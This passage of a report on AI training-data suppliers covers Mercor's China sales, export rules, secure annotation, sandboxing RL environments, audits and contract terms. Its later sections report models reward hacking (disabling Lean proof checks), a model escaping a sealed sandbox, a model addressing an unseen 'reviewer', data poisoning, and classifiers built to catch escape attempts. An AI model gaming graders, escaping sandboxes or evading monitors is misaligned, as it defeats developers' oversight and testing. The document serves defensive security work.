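The buyer might instead use only the problems and graders, for reinforcement learning. Its model would learn from its own attempts, and Claude would have influenced only the problems and the grading criteria. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that this kind of training needs little from a stronger model. A few answers from the stronger model help a weak model get started, but the weak model can also make many attempts, keep the successful ones and train on those. However, if a supplier uses an American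 model as the grader, that model's judgment affects the reward for every attempt.

There is strong evidence for the first step. Dagher writes that suppliers use leading models to generate data and to judge other models' attempts. TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* reports that Mercor says it spends three times as much on inference (running AI models) as on salaries. But Mercor also uses AI to interview applicants, so this spending doesn't show how many of its tasks a model wrote. It also doesn't show whose models Mercor used or whether their outputs reached Chinese customers. The later steps could happen, but this evidence doesn't show that they have.

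A supplier that deliberately leaked a customer's information would take a large commercial risk. If one American developer provided 15% of Mercor's revenue and left because of a leak, Mercor would lose more than seven times what it earned from all its Chinese customers in the second quarter. This gives the company a good reason to keep its customers' information separate, but it gives much less reason to an employee who wants to impress a new client.

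### The dispute over Mercor

In early December 2026, founders of two other suppliers, Micro1 and Scale AI, publicly criticized Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers. The Russian business site RB.RU, citing Forbes, reported an accusation that Mercor had sold data from OpenAI and Anthropic to China (Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*). Foody denied helping anyone copy the two companies' models and said Chinese customers bring in less than 1% of Mercor's revenue. The critics have an interest in damaging Mercor, since Micro1 competes with it and Scale is suing it, but Foody has just as strong an interest in making the Chinese business look small. Neither side seems to have published contracts or data that would settle the matter.

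Foody's figure is less than half of the 2% that Forbes reported for the second quarter, but both could be right. Mercor told investors that it expected to reach an annualized $2.8 billion by the end of 2026, according to 茄子, which is $700 million a quarter. If Chinese customers were still paying $6 million to $10 million a quarter, their share would have fallen to between 0.9% and 1.4% because the rest of the business grew. Foody may also have meant a different period or counted customers differently, for instance by leaving out Chinese companies' subsidiaries in Singapore. Without knowing the period, outsiders can't tell whether Mercor's Chinese sales fell, stayed level or rose.

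The percentage is also a poor measure of leakage, because a contract worth 0.1% of Mercor's revenue could include a reused rubric that took an American developer months to write.

### Strategic asset or ordinary trade

Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican who used to chair the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants suppliers to choose between Chinese customers and government contracts. He told the New York Post that American companies "package up our best human expertise and sell it" to firms tied to the Chinese military. The House Homeland Security Committee lists the supply of American data as one reason for Chinese developers' progress. *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (Christensen, 2026) covers a similar warning in the CASE report.

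McCaul's proposal would put the most pressure on suppliers that do a lot of government work, and a supplier that does none could ignore it. Any government contracts Mercor has make up at most about 9% of its revenue, which is the share it earns outside foundation models.

Chinese state media defend the trade. *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI devt* (2026), a Global Times article reprinted by People's Daily Online, argues that cost, quality and efficiency drive the cooperation, with American firms selling expert work and Chinese firms selling cheaper, large-scale annotation. It also warns that American restrictions will encourage China to become self-reliant. State media represent one side of the dispute, but Roko's Basilisk, which has no such allegiance, also thinks the individual deals look like normal business expansion. A lawyer who writes contract problems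 for Tencent is selling professional knowledge, as lawyers do for foreign clients every day.

The two sides disagree partly about how much Chinese developers need these suppliers. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who visited most of the leading Chinese developers in the spring of 2026, found "almost no data industry" there comparable to America's, according to Dagher. China has no counterpart to Scale, Surge or Mercor, according to the newsletter Interconnect. Dagher concludes that American data is valuable to China because it is hard to replace. But according to bayesiansapien's notes on Lambert's visits (2026), Chinese developers build RL data and environments themselves because the quality of local suppliers is poor. If they already build most of what they use, losing American suppliers would hurt them less.

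Beren's account gives some support to Dagher. Beren thinks reinforcement learning is usually held back by unreliable graders and a shortage of varied environments that resist reward hacking. The American suppliers specialize in environments of this kind and reliable graders. SemiAnalysis's claim about Kimi and GLM fits this view, but Moonshot and Z.ai were improving many things at once, and nobody has published a comparison of either model trained with and without purchased environments.

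Interconnect attributes copying from American models partly to some Chinese developers' lack of data. If that is right, cutting off sales of expert data might also lead developers to copy more.

### What American rules cover

Dagher, a law and doctoral student at Yale, writes that virtually no American laws govern suppliers' dealings with Chinese AI companies. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China but has no comparable rule for training data.

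The closest existing rule is the Justice Department's Data Security Program, which is based on an executive order President Biden signed in February 2024. The regulations, written by April 2025, prohibit or restrict sales of Americans' sensitive personal data in bulk to China and other "countries of concern", with civil and criminal penalties. For example, a broker can't sell a large set of Americans' location records or genetic data to a Chinese company. But section 202.249 excludes data that doesn't relate to an individual, including trade secrets, so the rule doesn't cover a rubric for grading legal memos or a copy of Excel with 300 tasks, though it might cover a large collection of recordings of Americans' faces.

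Dagher's "virtually" may matter for some customers. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List. American companies generally need a license to send a listed company software or technology covered by the export rules. An RL environment is software, so the requirement could apply to one built for Zhipu. It applies less clearly when annotators in another country rank answers from a customer's model, because the supplier is mainly selling labor. No official seems to have said publicly how the list applies to training data, and there is no public evidence that a supplier has broken the rule.

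Dagher proposes a new executive order that would extend the Data Security Program to "AI development services", including RL environments and expert-written reasoning. Suppliers could not sell to Chinese developers on a government list. For any other customer, they would have to establish who owns it and what the data will train, and they would be liable if they ignored obvious warning signs. Public datasets and open-source environments would stay exempt, partly to avoid conflicts with free speech protections and with a law that limits the president's power to restrict "informational materials".

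Dagher argues that enforcement would be easier for suppliers than for chatbots, because suppliers have a handful of well-known customers rather than millions. Existing law also pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties, which could encourage reports from some of the tens of thousands of contractors who see the work. But those contractors often don't know who the customer is, so many would have nothing to report.

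A Chinese developer could also buy through an intermediary or from a supplier outside the United States. Palazzolo reports in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* that Appen, an Australian company, already serves Chinese model builders. Dagher accepts that some data would still get through and argues that raising China's costs is worthwhile anyway, as it is with chips. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how quickly other suppliers could match the American ones. As of early December 2026, the White House doesn't seem to have adopted the proposal.

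China may also restrict the trade. Its commerce ministry has reportedly consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting transfers of their important training data abroad, according to Dagher. A supplier with customers in both countries could then face two governments that each want to keep those customers' data at home.

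## Secure workspaces, isolation and checks on delivered work

Suppliers and developers can use technical controls where laws and promises leave gaps. Suppliers restrict what annotators can see and copy, and developers check deliveries and isolate software. Most public descriptions of these controls come from companies that sell or run them, and few include measurements of how well the controls work.

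### Guarded rooms and remote desktops

A secure annotation environment is a restricted workplace or remote desktop that limits what annotators can see, copy or send. The strictest version is a guarded room, like the one the supplier Sigma.ai describes in *Minimizing the Risks of Outsourced Data Annotation*. Annotators need a badge and a biometric scan to enter the building, and a guard with a metal detector keeps phones out of the work area. According to *Designing secure facilities for sensitive data annotation*, Sigma also set up a dedicated site in ten weeks for a maker of consumer hardware. More than 100 annotators worked there, and those from other projects couldn't enter. Sigma doesn't seem to have published a test of either site, such as a staged attempt to smuggle in a phone.

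A phone ban prevents workers from photographing what they see, but not from describing it later. The Decoder reports that the Nairobi offices where annotators labeled footage from Meta's glasses had cameras everywhere and banned personal phones, and that the annotators had signed extensive non-disclosure agreements. They still described the footage to Swedish journalists. In the Roomba case, by contrast, annotators shared the actual images. These rules protect the people in the footage, but they also make it harder for workers to document a practice the public may want to know about.

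Guarded rooms suit work that 100 people in one city can do. A developer that needs 40 tax lawyers from a dozen countries will probably have to let them work at home, and the supplier can give them a remote desktop. The task runs on the supplier's server, which sends the annotator only a picture of the screen, so a stolen laptop contains very little. The supplier turns off copying, downloading and printing, and the server can erase the session when it ends.

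Appen (2019) advertised that its remote desktop system made home working as secure as a guarded site, but offered no evidence. A worker at home can photograph the screen with a phone unnoticed, and ordinary software can convert the photograph to text. The remote desktop still slows a thief down, because photographing 2,000 pages at ten seconds each takes more than five hours, whereas downloading them might take seconds.

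The closest thing to a published test of workspace restrictions looked at chatbot use rather than leaks. Xu and Malkin disabled copy and paste for participants on MTurk, but many still seemed to use AI.

### Limiting what each annotator knows

A supplier can give each annotator access to only one project, so that a thief who steals an annotator's password can reach only that project. Encord, which makes annotation software, lets customers choose who can see each dataset, and logs logins, submitted labels and changes to permissions. But Encord's workspace administrators can join any project in their workspace, so a thief with an administrator's password could reach all of them.

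Developers can also remove details that annotators don't need. The US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain recommend masking, which replaces sensitive details with realistic false ones (NSA, *AI Data Security*, 2025). An annotator can judge whether a reply to a billing complaint is polite without seeing the customer's real name or account number. Masking helps less when the private detail is part of the task, as with video of someone's home.

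A supplier can try to hide the customer's identity by giving the project a code name and deleting the developer's name from instructions and model answers, but this is weak protection. Business Insider connected Scale's open files to xAI despite the code name Project Xylophone, and an annotator who chats with a live model can ask who made it. A competitor can also use a good rubric without knowing who wrote it.

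If a document leaks despite these limits, a hidden mark may reveal whose copy it was. For example, a supplier could pick ten places in its instructions where either of two wordings would do. That gives 2^10, or 1,024, versions, enough to give each of 1,000 annotators a unique copy. Because the mark is in the wording, it is still readable in a photograph. A photograph that shows only three of the ten places would narrow the search to about 125 people.

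An annotator can remove the mark by rewriting the text. Two annotators who compare copies will find about five differences and can change those passages. If the account is rented, the mark identifies the account holder, who may never have seen the document. No supplier seems to have published results from using such marks.

### What monitoring costs workers

Mercor has annotators run Insightful, a program that takes a few screenshots an hour while their work timer is on. Mercor looks for idle time, shared accounts and forbidden use of AI, and can cut a worker's pay or suspend the account. If the program took six screenshots an hour at random moments, it would have about an 18% chance (1 − (58/60)^6) of catching someone who spent two minutes pasting a confidential document into another program, but it would not catch someone who photographed the screen with a phone.

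The public evidence for this monitoring is about billing. According to a promotional story on People Managing People, Mercor, an Insightful customer, saved hundreds of thousands of dollars by verifying remote work. The story contains no evidence about leaks.

Mercor says the monitoring program accesses personal files only if workers open them while the timer is running. Many people work on their own computers, however, so a screenshot could capture a private message on the screen. The supplier then has to protect the screenshots as well. According to Hausfeld, the intruder who broke into Mercor allegedly took some of them. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* reports that plaintiffs also allege that Mercor shared monitoring data with its clients.

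Developers monitor their own annotators too. xAI told the staff who train its Grok chatbot to install a tracking program by July 11, even on personal computers, then said they could wait, according to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Puts His AI Company's Employees Under Surveillance*. Lending annotators a work computer would remove most of the privacy problem, but the expense is hard to justify for someone who stays on a project for a week.

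Since July 17, 2026, Mercor has also blocked logins through VPNs and proxies, with no individual exceptions. The block includes Apple's iCloud Private Relay, which many subscribers have on by default. Someone who relies on a VPN to avoid government surveillance has to give it up or stop working for Mercor. The block may not stop someone who logs in to a rented account through a residential proxy.

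### Accepting and withdrawing a delivery

A developer can order work in stages, for example by buying 1,000 items from a new supplier and checking them closely before ordering 10,000. This limits the damage from a careless supplier, but a patient attacker can do honest work until the large order arrives.

The developer can also store each supplier's files separately and record who made each item, when, and under which version of the instructions. If four of 200 annotators turn out to have copied from a chatbot, the developer can delete their items and keep the rest. This requires the supplier to share a permanent ID for each annotator and to know when one person has several accounts.

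The NSA recommends digital signatures for training datasets, including those for RLHF, to detect later tampering. A program computes a short code, called a hash, from a file's contents, and the signature ties that hash to whoever approved the file. Changing a single label changes the hash. The guidance also calls for a log that people can add to but not edit, and for a check before every training run. If the check fails, the developer should abort the run and audit the database. These measures don't detect labels that were already wrong when someone signed the file.

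Searching for duplicates can expose annotators who copy one another, or several accounts that use one chatbot. Near-duplicates may differ by a few words, so the software has to compare wording as well as hashes to find them. Outlier checks, which look for items unlike the rest, may remove an expert's rare correct answer and keep a planted answer that looks ordinary. *Malice in Agentland* found that demonstrations recorded in a poisoned environment could get past two layers of AI judges.

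The NSA acknowledges that filtering bad data out of huge datasets is "a best-effort endeavor". Its advice to outnumber poisoned examples with clean ones now looks doubtful. Souly et al. and Clarke et al. later found attacks that extra clean data did not weaken, so removing a bad batch is safer than diluting it.

Deleting a batch of data after a model has trained on it does not undo the training. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had apparently picked up the habit in environments that did mention one. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint (a copy of the model) saved before the habit appeared, and changed the environments before continuing.

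Returning to an earlier checkpoint removes the effects of bad data only if the checkpoint predates that data. If a developer shuffles a supplier's 50,000 items evenly among 1,000,000, the model will probably train on one of them within the first few dozen, and no useful checkpoint will be clean. If the developer holds a new supplier's data until the last fifth of training, it can withdraw the data and keep the first four-fifths of the training.

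### From receipt to a sealed sandbox

RL environments need further checks because they contain programs. Suppose a developer buys a copy of a customer-records application with 300 tasks. It will probably arrive as a Docker container. The developer quarantines it on a machine with no access to anything valuable. The developer also asks the supplier for the source code and build instructions, because a finished container is hard to inspect.

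The developer then builds its own copy of the container from the source. OpenEnv, a project that Hugging Face and Meta started in October 2025, now hosts more than 4,000 environments. *RFC008 Environment auto validation*, a proposal for OpenEnv by zkwentz, jspisak and Darktex, would require two builds from the same source to produce an identical digest, a hash of the result. It also calls for a signature, a machine-readable list of software components, and no project history in the container. If the developer's build matches the one the supplier delivered, the supplier has not added anything that is missing from the source, but any malicious code in the source will be in both builds.

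The developer also has to pin every outside package to an exact version, or the build itself could fetch malware, as with LiteLLM.

Next, scanners check the listed components for known flaws and search the files for passwords and keys. The developer removes any passwords or keys found, so that neither hostile code nor the model can steal them. Scanning can be dangerous too. Anthropic believes the scanner that leaked its credentials to Claude Mythos 5 had treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. A scanner that runs unknown software should therefore have no useful credentials.

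*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) combines such checks into a gate that allows, quarantines or blocks each outside component. It outlines how to test the gate on malicious packages and backdoored models, but gives no results.

A training environment can run in a sandbox, an isolated space for untrusted programs. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, runs about three million sandboxes a day in one part of its system, according to *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026). The training servers and the sandboxes are on separate networks, and every request between them goes through a single gateway. Each sandbox has its own network rules, which can, for example, allow Python packages from PyPI and block JavaScript packages from npm.

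Containers on one machine share an operating system kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could let code escape. A microVM, a small virtual machine, has its own kernel and a stronger boundary. One of DeepSeek's machines can hold up to 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs, so the safer option could require four times as many machines. DeepSeek uses containers for most programming tasks and microVMs for security-sensitive ones. A microVM would be a good starting point for unfamiliar code from a supplier. Huang and colleagues mainly report results on speed and memory, which don't show how well the sandboxes contain hostile code.

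Network access should be off by default. Even a rule that allows only PyPI leaves a risk, because the LiteLLM malware spread through PyPI. The developer can instead keep its own copies of the packages a task needs. Anthropic blocks all outgoing traffic from its computing clusters unless someone permits it.

### Testing the seal

The open connection in Irregular's tests gives developers good reason to test an environment's isolation rather than assume it. They can run a short program inside the environment to check whether it can reach anything outside it.

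| What the program tries | Correct result | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Contact a server the developer owns outside the network | No connection | Shows whether ordinary internet access is off |
| Look up an outside domain name | No answer | Code can hide stolen data in the names it looks up |
| Ask the cloud provider's internal service for credentials | No answer | Some cloud machines give temporary keys to any program that asks |
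| Upload a file to the local package store | Refusal | The next environment might install the file |
| Contact another sandbox | No connection | One bad environment could otherwise tamper with others |

The developer should also run the test program on a machine with open access, where its attempts should succeed. Otherwise, a broken program would make every environment look sealed.

Anthropic asks outside companies that test its unreleased models for hacking ability to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape. The companies should supervise the attempt closely and ideally run it inside a second sandbox. A failed attempt shows only that one model didn't find a way out in the time it had. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown flaw.

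Isolation also protects the grader, within limits. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) examined six standard isolation measures, one at a time, against cheating that human reviewers had identified in public benchmark runs. Putting the grader in a separate environment removed most of the exposure in four of the paper's seven categories. None of the six measures helped with graders that fail open, for example by awarding a pass when their own test crashes, or with criteria that don't capture what the task's author wanted.

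In one run, a model had to prove a theorem in Lean, a program that checks proofs. The model's submission included a setting that turned off part of the checking. The isolated grader rebuilt the project with that setting, accepted an invalid proof and gave full marks.

### Blind solving and trial training

A sealed environment may still contain impossible tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that a task no model can pass might be impossible unless another annotator has solved it blind. In a blind solve, a second expert attempts the task with what the model would get, without the reference solution, and submits an answer to the grader. Success shows that the task is possible and that the grader accepts at least one solution its author didn't write, but not that the grader rejects bad ones.

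Suppose 60 of the 300 tasks are impossible and the expert solves 80% of the others. The expert will fail 108 tasks, of which only 60 (56%) are impossible. If a second, equally able expert attempts those 108 and makes independent mistakes, about 70 will remain unsolved, and 86% of those will be impossible. At four hours per attempt and Mercor's average pay of $85 an hour, the 408 attempts would cost about $139,000. The tasks would cost between $60,000 and $600,000 at the usual prices, so buyers have a reason to reserve blind solving for expensive tasks and those that models never pass.

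The developer can then train a small model in the environment before risking a large one. The OpenEnv proposal includes a run of about 500 steps on a known model to see whether it learns anything. A rising score doesn't show that the model is learning the intended task, because a model that learns to cheat also scores higher. zkwentz and colleagues list resistance to reward hacking among their requirements, but none of their acceptance tests checks for it directly. Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* describes automatic validation as planned work, and there appear to be no published results from it.

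Somebody therefore has to read the model's attempts. Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, gives this advice in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)* and recommends fixing any environment that fails more than 5% of the time. Some failures produce no error message. For example, a simulated sales database may return old records under heavy load. A model that makes a sensible decision based on those records then receives a low score and learns to avoid the correct procedure. A trial with ten copies of an environment running at once could miss a fault that appears with 10,000. It can also miss a backdoor that emerges only after the developer merges the material with other data, as in Clarke and colleagues' experiments.

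### Watching the first training run

Anthropic has built a classifier to detect escape attempts and unexpected internet access in its riskier environments. The evaluation version blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic modified the training version to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. If being caught merely lowered the model's score, training could teach the model to hide its attempts. Anthropic has not published how many escape attempts the classifier misses or how often it stops harmless work.

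On runs that human reviewers had labeled, Zheng and colleagues detected reward hacking with 96% accuracy from records kept by the surrounding infrastructure, compared with 36% from the model's transcript alone. Infrastructure records can show, for example, which files reached the grader, while the transcript contains only the model's inputs and outputs.

Automated monitors also found sandbox misconfigurations that models had used in Anthropic's recent evaluations, although none led to a break-in outside the sandbox. Anthropic now requires each fixed environment to pass a new review before it can enter another training run. It paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks in the summer of 2026, and some were still waiting for human review at the end of August.

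## Certifications, contracts and audit rights

A developer can scan a delivered container, but it can't see from outside how a supplier stores rubrics or vets annotators. To assess those practices, it relies mostly on auditors' reports and the supplier's contractual promises. The law requires some of those promises, mainly when the work involves personal data.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

American technology companies commonly show customers a SOC 2 report, which gives an accountant's opinion on the company's security controls (the rules and systems that protect its data). The supplier pays for the audit. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the report contains management's description of the system, management's assertion that the description is fair, and the accountant's opinion. The Department of Labor's *Cybersecurity Issues Affecting Health Benefit Plans* (2022) explains, in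 a comparison of audits, that the accountant tests the controls in that description. The audit can therefore miss a weakness in something management didn't describe.

Suppose a supplier has a rule that managers must remove an annotator's access within a day of the project's end. For a Type 1 SOC report, the auditor checks on one date that the rule is sensible and that a system exists to carry it out, so a new supplier can get the report before it has removed any annotator's access. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also checks whether managers followed the rule over a period, which lasts 6 to 18 months according to Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports*.

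In a SOC 2 Type 2 audit, auditors check a sample of days from the audit period, according to KirkpatrickPrice's *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2*. If a control failed on 10 days in a year and the auditor picked 25 days at random, the sample would have about a 49% chance of missing all 10. An auditor who finds failures lists them but may still give a favorable opinion overall, so a customer learns more from that list than from the SOC 2 badge on the supplier's website.

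Every SOC 2 report covers security, but the supplier chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. The supplier can also leave out its subcontractors' controls, as long as the report discloses this. So a report might cover a supplier's labeling platform and its cloud servers, but not an agency in Nairobi that does the labeling or the shared documents where managers write the instructions.

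Scale AI held several well-known certificates in June 2025, when reporters found that anyone with a link could open its customers' manuals. Customers usually see SOC 2 reports only under a confidentiality agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether Scale's auditors missed the problem or never had to look at its Google Docs. It is less clear which certificates Mercor held when it was breached in March 2026.

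### ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification body checks that a company assesses its risks, chooses controls to deal with them and reviews the results. The certificate usually lasts three years, with shorter annual audits in between.

The supplier decides which of its offices, teams and systems the certificate covers. It also writes a statement listing which of the standard's 93 reference controls it applies and why it omits the others. If it has many similar sites, the auditors may visit only some of them, commonly the square root of the total, so a supplier with 25 annotation offices could expect visits to five. A customer should ask for the statement as well as the certificate, because the certificate doesn't show which controls the supplier omitted.

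ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to managing AI. It is more relevant to a developer buying data, because its reference controls cover data quality, data origin, and relations between suppliers and customers. But the auditor checks whether the company has a process for judging data quality and doesn't relabel a sample to check the labels, so a supplier with an orderly process could deliver a poisoned batch and keep its certificate.

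SOC 2 audits don't usually test the quality of labeled data either. Processing integrity is the SOC 2 category closest to data quality, but an auditor who tests it would typically check that the system processed labels completely and as intended. The system would pass even if the annotator had copied the labels from a chatbot.

### The dispute over Delve

These audits are useful only if the auditor is independent. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a startup that prepares companies for audits, of undermining that independence. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Delve was founded in 2023, promised to use AI agents to get companies certified in days instead of weeks or months, and said in January 2026 that it had more than 1,000 customers.

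*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleged that the compliance company Delve produced fake evidence and wrote conclusions for audit firms that approved them without real checks. The company also allegedly told customers they were fully compliant when they had skipped major requirements. Delve has denied the allegations, according to *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM, an AI project hit by malware* (TechCrunch, 2026).

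The main evidence came from a leak in late 2025, when a public Google spreadsheet linked to hundreds of confidential draft audit reports. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* says that an analysis of 494 SOC 2 reports found auditors' conclusions and test results written in advance. A description of a company's systems could reasonably begin as a template, because many startups use the same cloud services, but nobody can know test results before doing the tests. The drafts are stronger evidence than an anonymous accusation alone, but they don't show what auditors did before signing the final versions. No court seems to have ruled on the allegations. Delve has left Y Combinator, the startup program that backed it, but that doesn't settle whether the allegations are true.

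Delve's low prices and speed gave customers some reason for doubt. Captain Compliance reports that some paid as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for a package that included SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and HIPAA, the American health privacy law. If an auditor charges $200 an hour, $15,000 pays for 75 hours of work on all three, even if Delve keeps nothing. A Type 2 report also has to cover months of operation, which software can't shorten even if it speeds up the paperwork.

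LiteLLM, the free tool through which malware reached Mercor, was a Delve customer. According to TierZero's *AI Supply Chain Trust Gap*, LiteLLM's website displayed SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certifications when attackers uploaded the malicious versions. TechCrunch points out that SOC 2 is supposed to cover a company's policies on outside software, but that malware can still get through. TierZero therefore overstates what the certifications do when it writes that they were supposed to prevent exactly this kind of attack. The attackers had stolen a maintainer's credentials by way of a security scanner, and they could have done the same to a company with genuine certificates, so the attack is not evidence that LiteLLM's were false.

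Certificates may not have influenced Mercor's use of LiteLLM. A programmer can install a free package with one command, and there is no purchase to prompt anyone to ask for an audit report. Free software also normally comes without a warranty.

IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that a company that relied in good faith on a false audit report can still be liable to its own customers and regulators. For example, a supplier that promised in a contract to maintain SOC 2 compliance could unknowingly be in breach. A developer can reduce this risk by checking that the audit firm is licensed, calling the firm to confirm that it issued the report, and asking who chose and paid the firm.

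### The main contract terms

Developers and suppliers rarely publish their contracts, and stock market rules probably require them to disclose few. Publicly traded American companies must publish contracts on which their business substantially depends, but ordinary purchases are generally exempt. A developer that can get similar data from several suppliers may therefore not have to publish its contracts with any of them.

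Such companies must also describe the risks to their business, but these descriptions are their own account. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged its accuracy or adequacy. Risk disclosures generally warn investors what could go wrong, without showing which promises a company obtained from its suppliers.

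The table gives simple model wording for ten terms that a developer could ask for. A lawyer would add definitions and exceptions.

| Term | Model wording |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality | The supplier will use the customer's material only for this project and show it only to people who need it for their work. |
| Subcontractors | The supplier will name each subcontractor and wait for written approval before sending it any work. |
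| Same duties down the chain | Each subcontractor will accept these terms in writing, and the supplier will answer for its failures. |
| AI tools | Nobody will put project material into an AI tool, or deliver work that one wrote, without the customer's written consent. |
| Exclusivity | The supplier will not sell these tasks, or tasks adapted from them, to anyone else for two years. |
| Breach notice | The supplier will warn the customer within 24 hours of suspecting that an outsider has reached its material or credentials. |
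| Deletion | Within 30 days of the project's end, the supplier and its subcontractors will delete all copies and confirm this in writing. |
| Rights | The supplier has the right to license everything it delivers for training AI models. |
| Indemnity | The supplier will cover the customer's losses, and any claims by others, that result from breaking these terms. |
| Audit | The customer or its auditor may inspect records, systems and workplaces on five days' notice, and immediately after a breach. |

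When a developer approves subcontractors, it relies on what the supplier knows about them. A supplier can name the agency it hired and still not know that the agency recruits students through WhatsApp, or that an approved annotator has rented out an account. The developer usually has no contract with the agency, so it has to pursue the supplier for the agency's mistakes. The supplier should therefore accept responsibility for the whole subcontracting chain.

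A ban on AI tools protects the developer's secrets, which an annotator might paste into a chatbot, and preserves the value of human judgments. Mercor's contracts ban language models, but contractors told Cox that people use them anyway. The clause still gives the supplier clear grounds to remove people who break it. If a supplier openly uses AI to write tasks, the developer needs to know which models it uses, because the large developers' terms of service generally forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. A developer that trains on tasks written by another developer's model could face a dispute.

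An exclusivity clause covers files more easily than it covers the supplier's knowledge. If the clause left out the words "adapted from them", a supplier could charge extra for sole use of a task, then change the names and numbers and sell it again. Even with those words, the developer would have to see the competitor's copy and then prove that a reworded rubric came from the developer's own project.

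Small differences in the wording of a breach clause can decide whether a warning is useful. Fireworks AI warned Uber three days after discovering that someone was misusing its credentials. A 72-hour deadline would have allowed roughly that delay, but a 24-hour deadline would have required a warning by the day the attacker got into Uber's environment. The deadline should also start when the supplier first suspects a breach, because confirming that someone copied data can take weeks.

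Deleting a supplier's copies of the data limits what an intruder can steal later, but it can also destroy evidence. A developer that finds a backdoor a year after delivery will need the records of who made each item, so it should get them before the supplier deletes its copies. The supplier's written confirmation doesn't prove that every copy is gone, since an annotator may have kept a screenshot.

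Rights and indemnity clauses are worth little if the supplier can't pay, for example because it is closing down. Suppliers also commonly limit what they will pay, often to a year's fees. Under a limit of one year's fees, a developer that pays $2 million a year and loses labeling instructions that cost $3.5 million to develop would bear at least $1.5 million of the loss. It may recover much less than $2 million, because it has to prove that the leak caused the loss. An indemnity that covers only claims by third parties would not cover the loss of the secret itself.

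### Why developers may not use their audit rights

An audit right lets a developer check whether a supplier keeps its other promises, but audits cost the developer money and take up the supplier's time. If 12 customers each inspected a supplier for five days a year, the supplier would host auditors for 60 days, about a quarter of its working year. Suppliers therefore have good reason to offer a SOC 2 report instead. A developer with a small contract may accept the report, because an inspection could cost a large share of the contract's value.

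The customer may also lack the power to insist on an inspection. RUSI argues that buyers of AI products often have neither the contractual leverage nor the technical visibility to check the supply chain behind them, and that each supplier can reasonably say it is only one link in that chain. The largest AI developers have more leverage because a few of them provide most of the data suppliers' revenue. But a developer that needs data quickly may not want to delay a project for an inspection.

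Notice periods make the audit visits that do take place less effective. With 30 days' notice, a supplier can close shared links and remove old accounts, so the auditor would not see that the system had been exposed for a year. Logs are harder to alter, so an auditor learns more from when a setting was last changed than from its current value.

Audits are also harder when AI developers share a supplier. One server log may record work for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the supplier can't show it to one of them without revealing something about the others. An independent auditor can avoid this problem by reporting only the findings. The customers then rely on that auditor much as they rely on the accountant behind a SOC 2 report.

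Home workers are even harder to audit. If a supplier's 1,000 annotators work from home in 30 countries, an auditor who visits its San Francisco office can meet managers and read policies but can't see where the annotators handle confidential material. Few contractors would agree to a home inspection, and privacy law in some countries might prevent one. The auditor can check login records and device settings, but neither would show whether someone had photographed the screen with a phone.

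Developers can make some checks without visiting the supplier. A customer could have discovered Scale's open documents by pasting a link into a browser that wasn't signed in. A developer can also pick 20 delivered items at random and ask the supplier to show who made each one, who reviewed it and what that person was paid. If 10% of all items had no proper record, the chance of finding at least one among the 20 would be 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The supplier could forge the records, but they would have to be consistent across payroll, login and quality data.

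### Terms that European privacy law requires

Article 28 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, makes several of these terms compulsory when one organization (the processor) handles personal data on behalf of another (the controller), which decides why and how to use the data. A developer that sends users' chats to a supplier for rating would normally be the controller and the supplier the processor.

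The contract must limit the supplier to the developer's documented instructions and require confidentiality from everyone who handles the data. When the work ends, the supplier must delete or return the data, as the developer chooses, unless the law requires it to keep a copy. The supplier must also allow and contribute to audits, including inspections.

The supplier needs the developer's written permission to hire a subcontractor. The permission can be for a particular firm or general. If it is general, the supplier must announce each change so that the developer can object. General permission is more convenient, but it lets a subcontractor start even if nobody at the developer has read the announcement. The subcontractor must accept the same data protection duties, and the first supplier remains fully liable to the developer for the subcontractor's failures to meet them. A supplier that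 uses the chats for its own purposes, such as training its own model, takes on a controller's legal responsibilities for that use.

The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024) says a developer should have the name, address and contact person of every processor and subcontractor, however low the risk. The developer doesn't have to collect every subcontract routinely, but it should check more thoroughly when the work poses a high risk to people. A developer could therefore know that an agency in Nairobi handles its users' recordings without having read the agency's contract.

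It is less clear whether the developer must also be able to name a self-employed annotator. The answer probably depends on whether the annotator works under the supplier's direct authority, like a temporary employee, or runs a separate business. If 5,000 freelancers counted as separate processors, the developer would need the name and address of each one.

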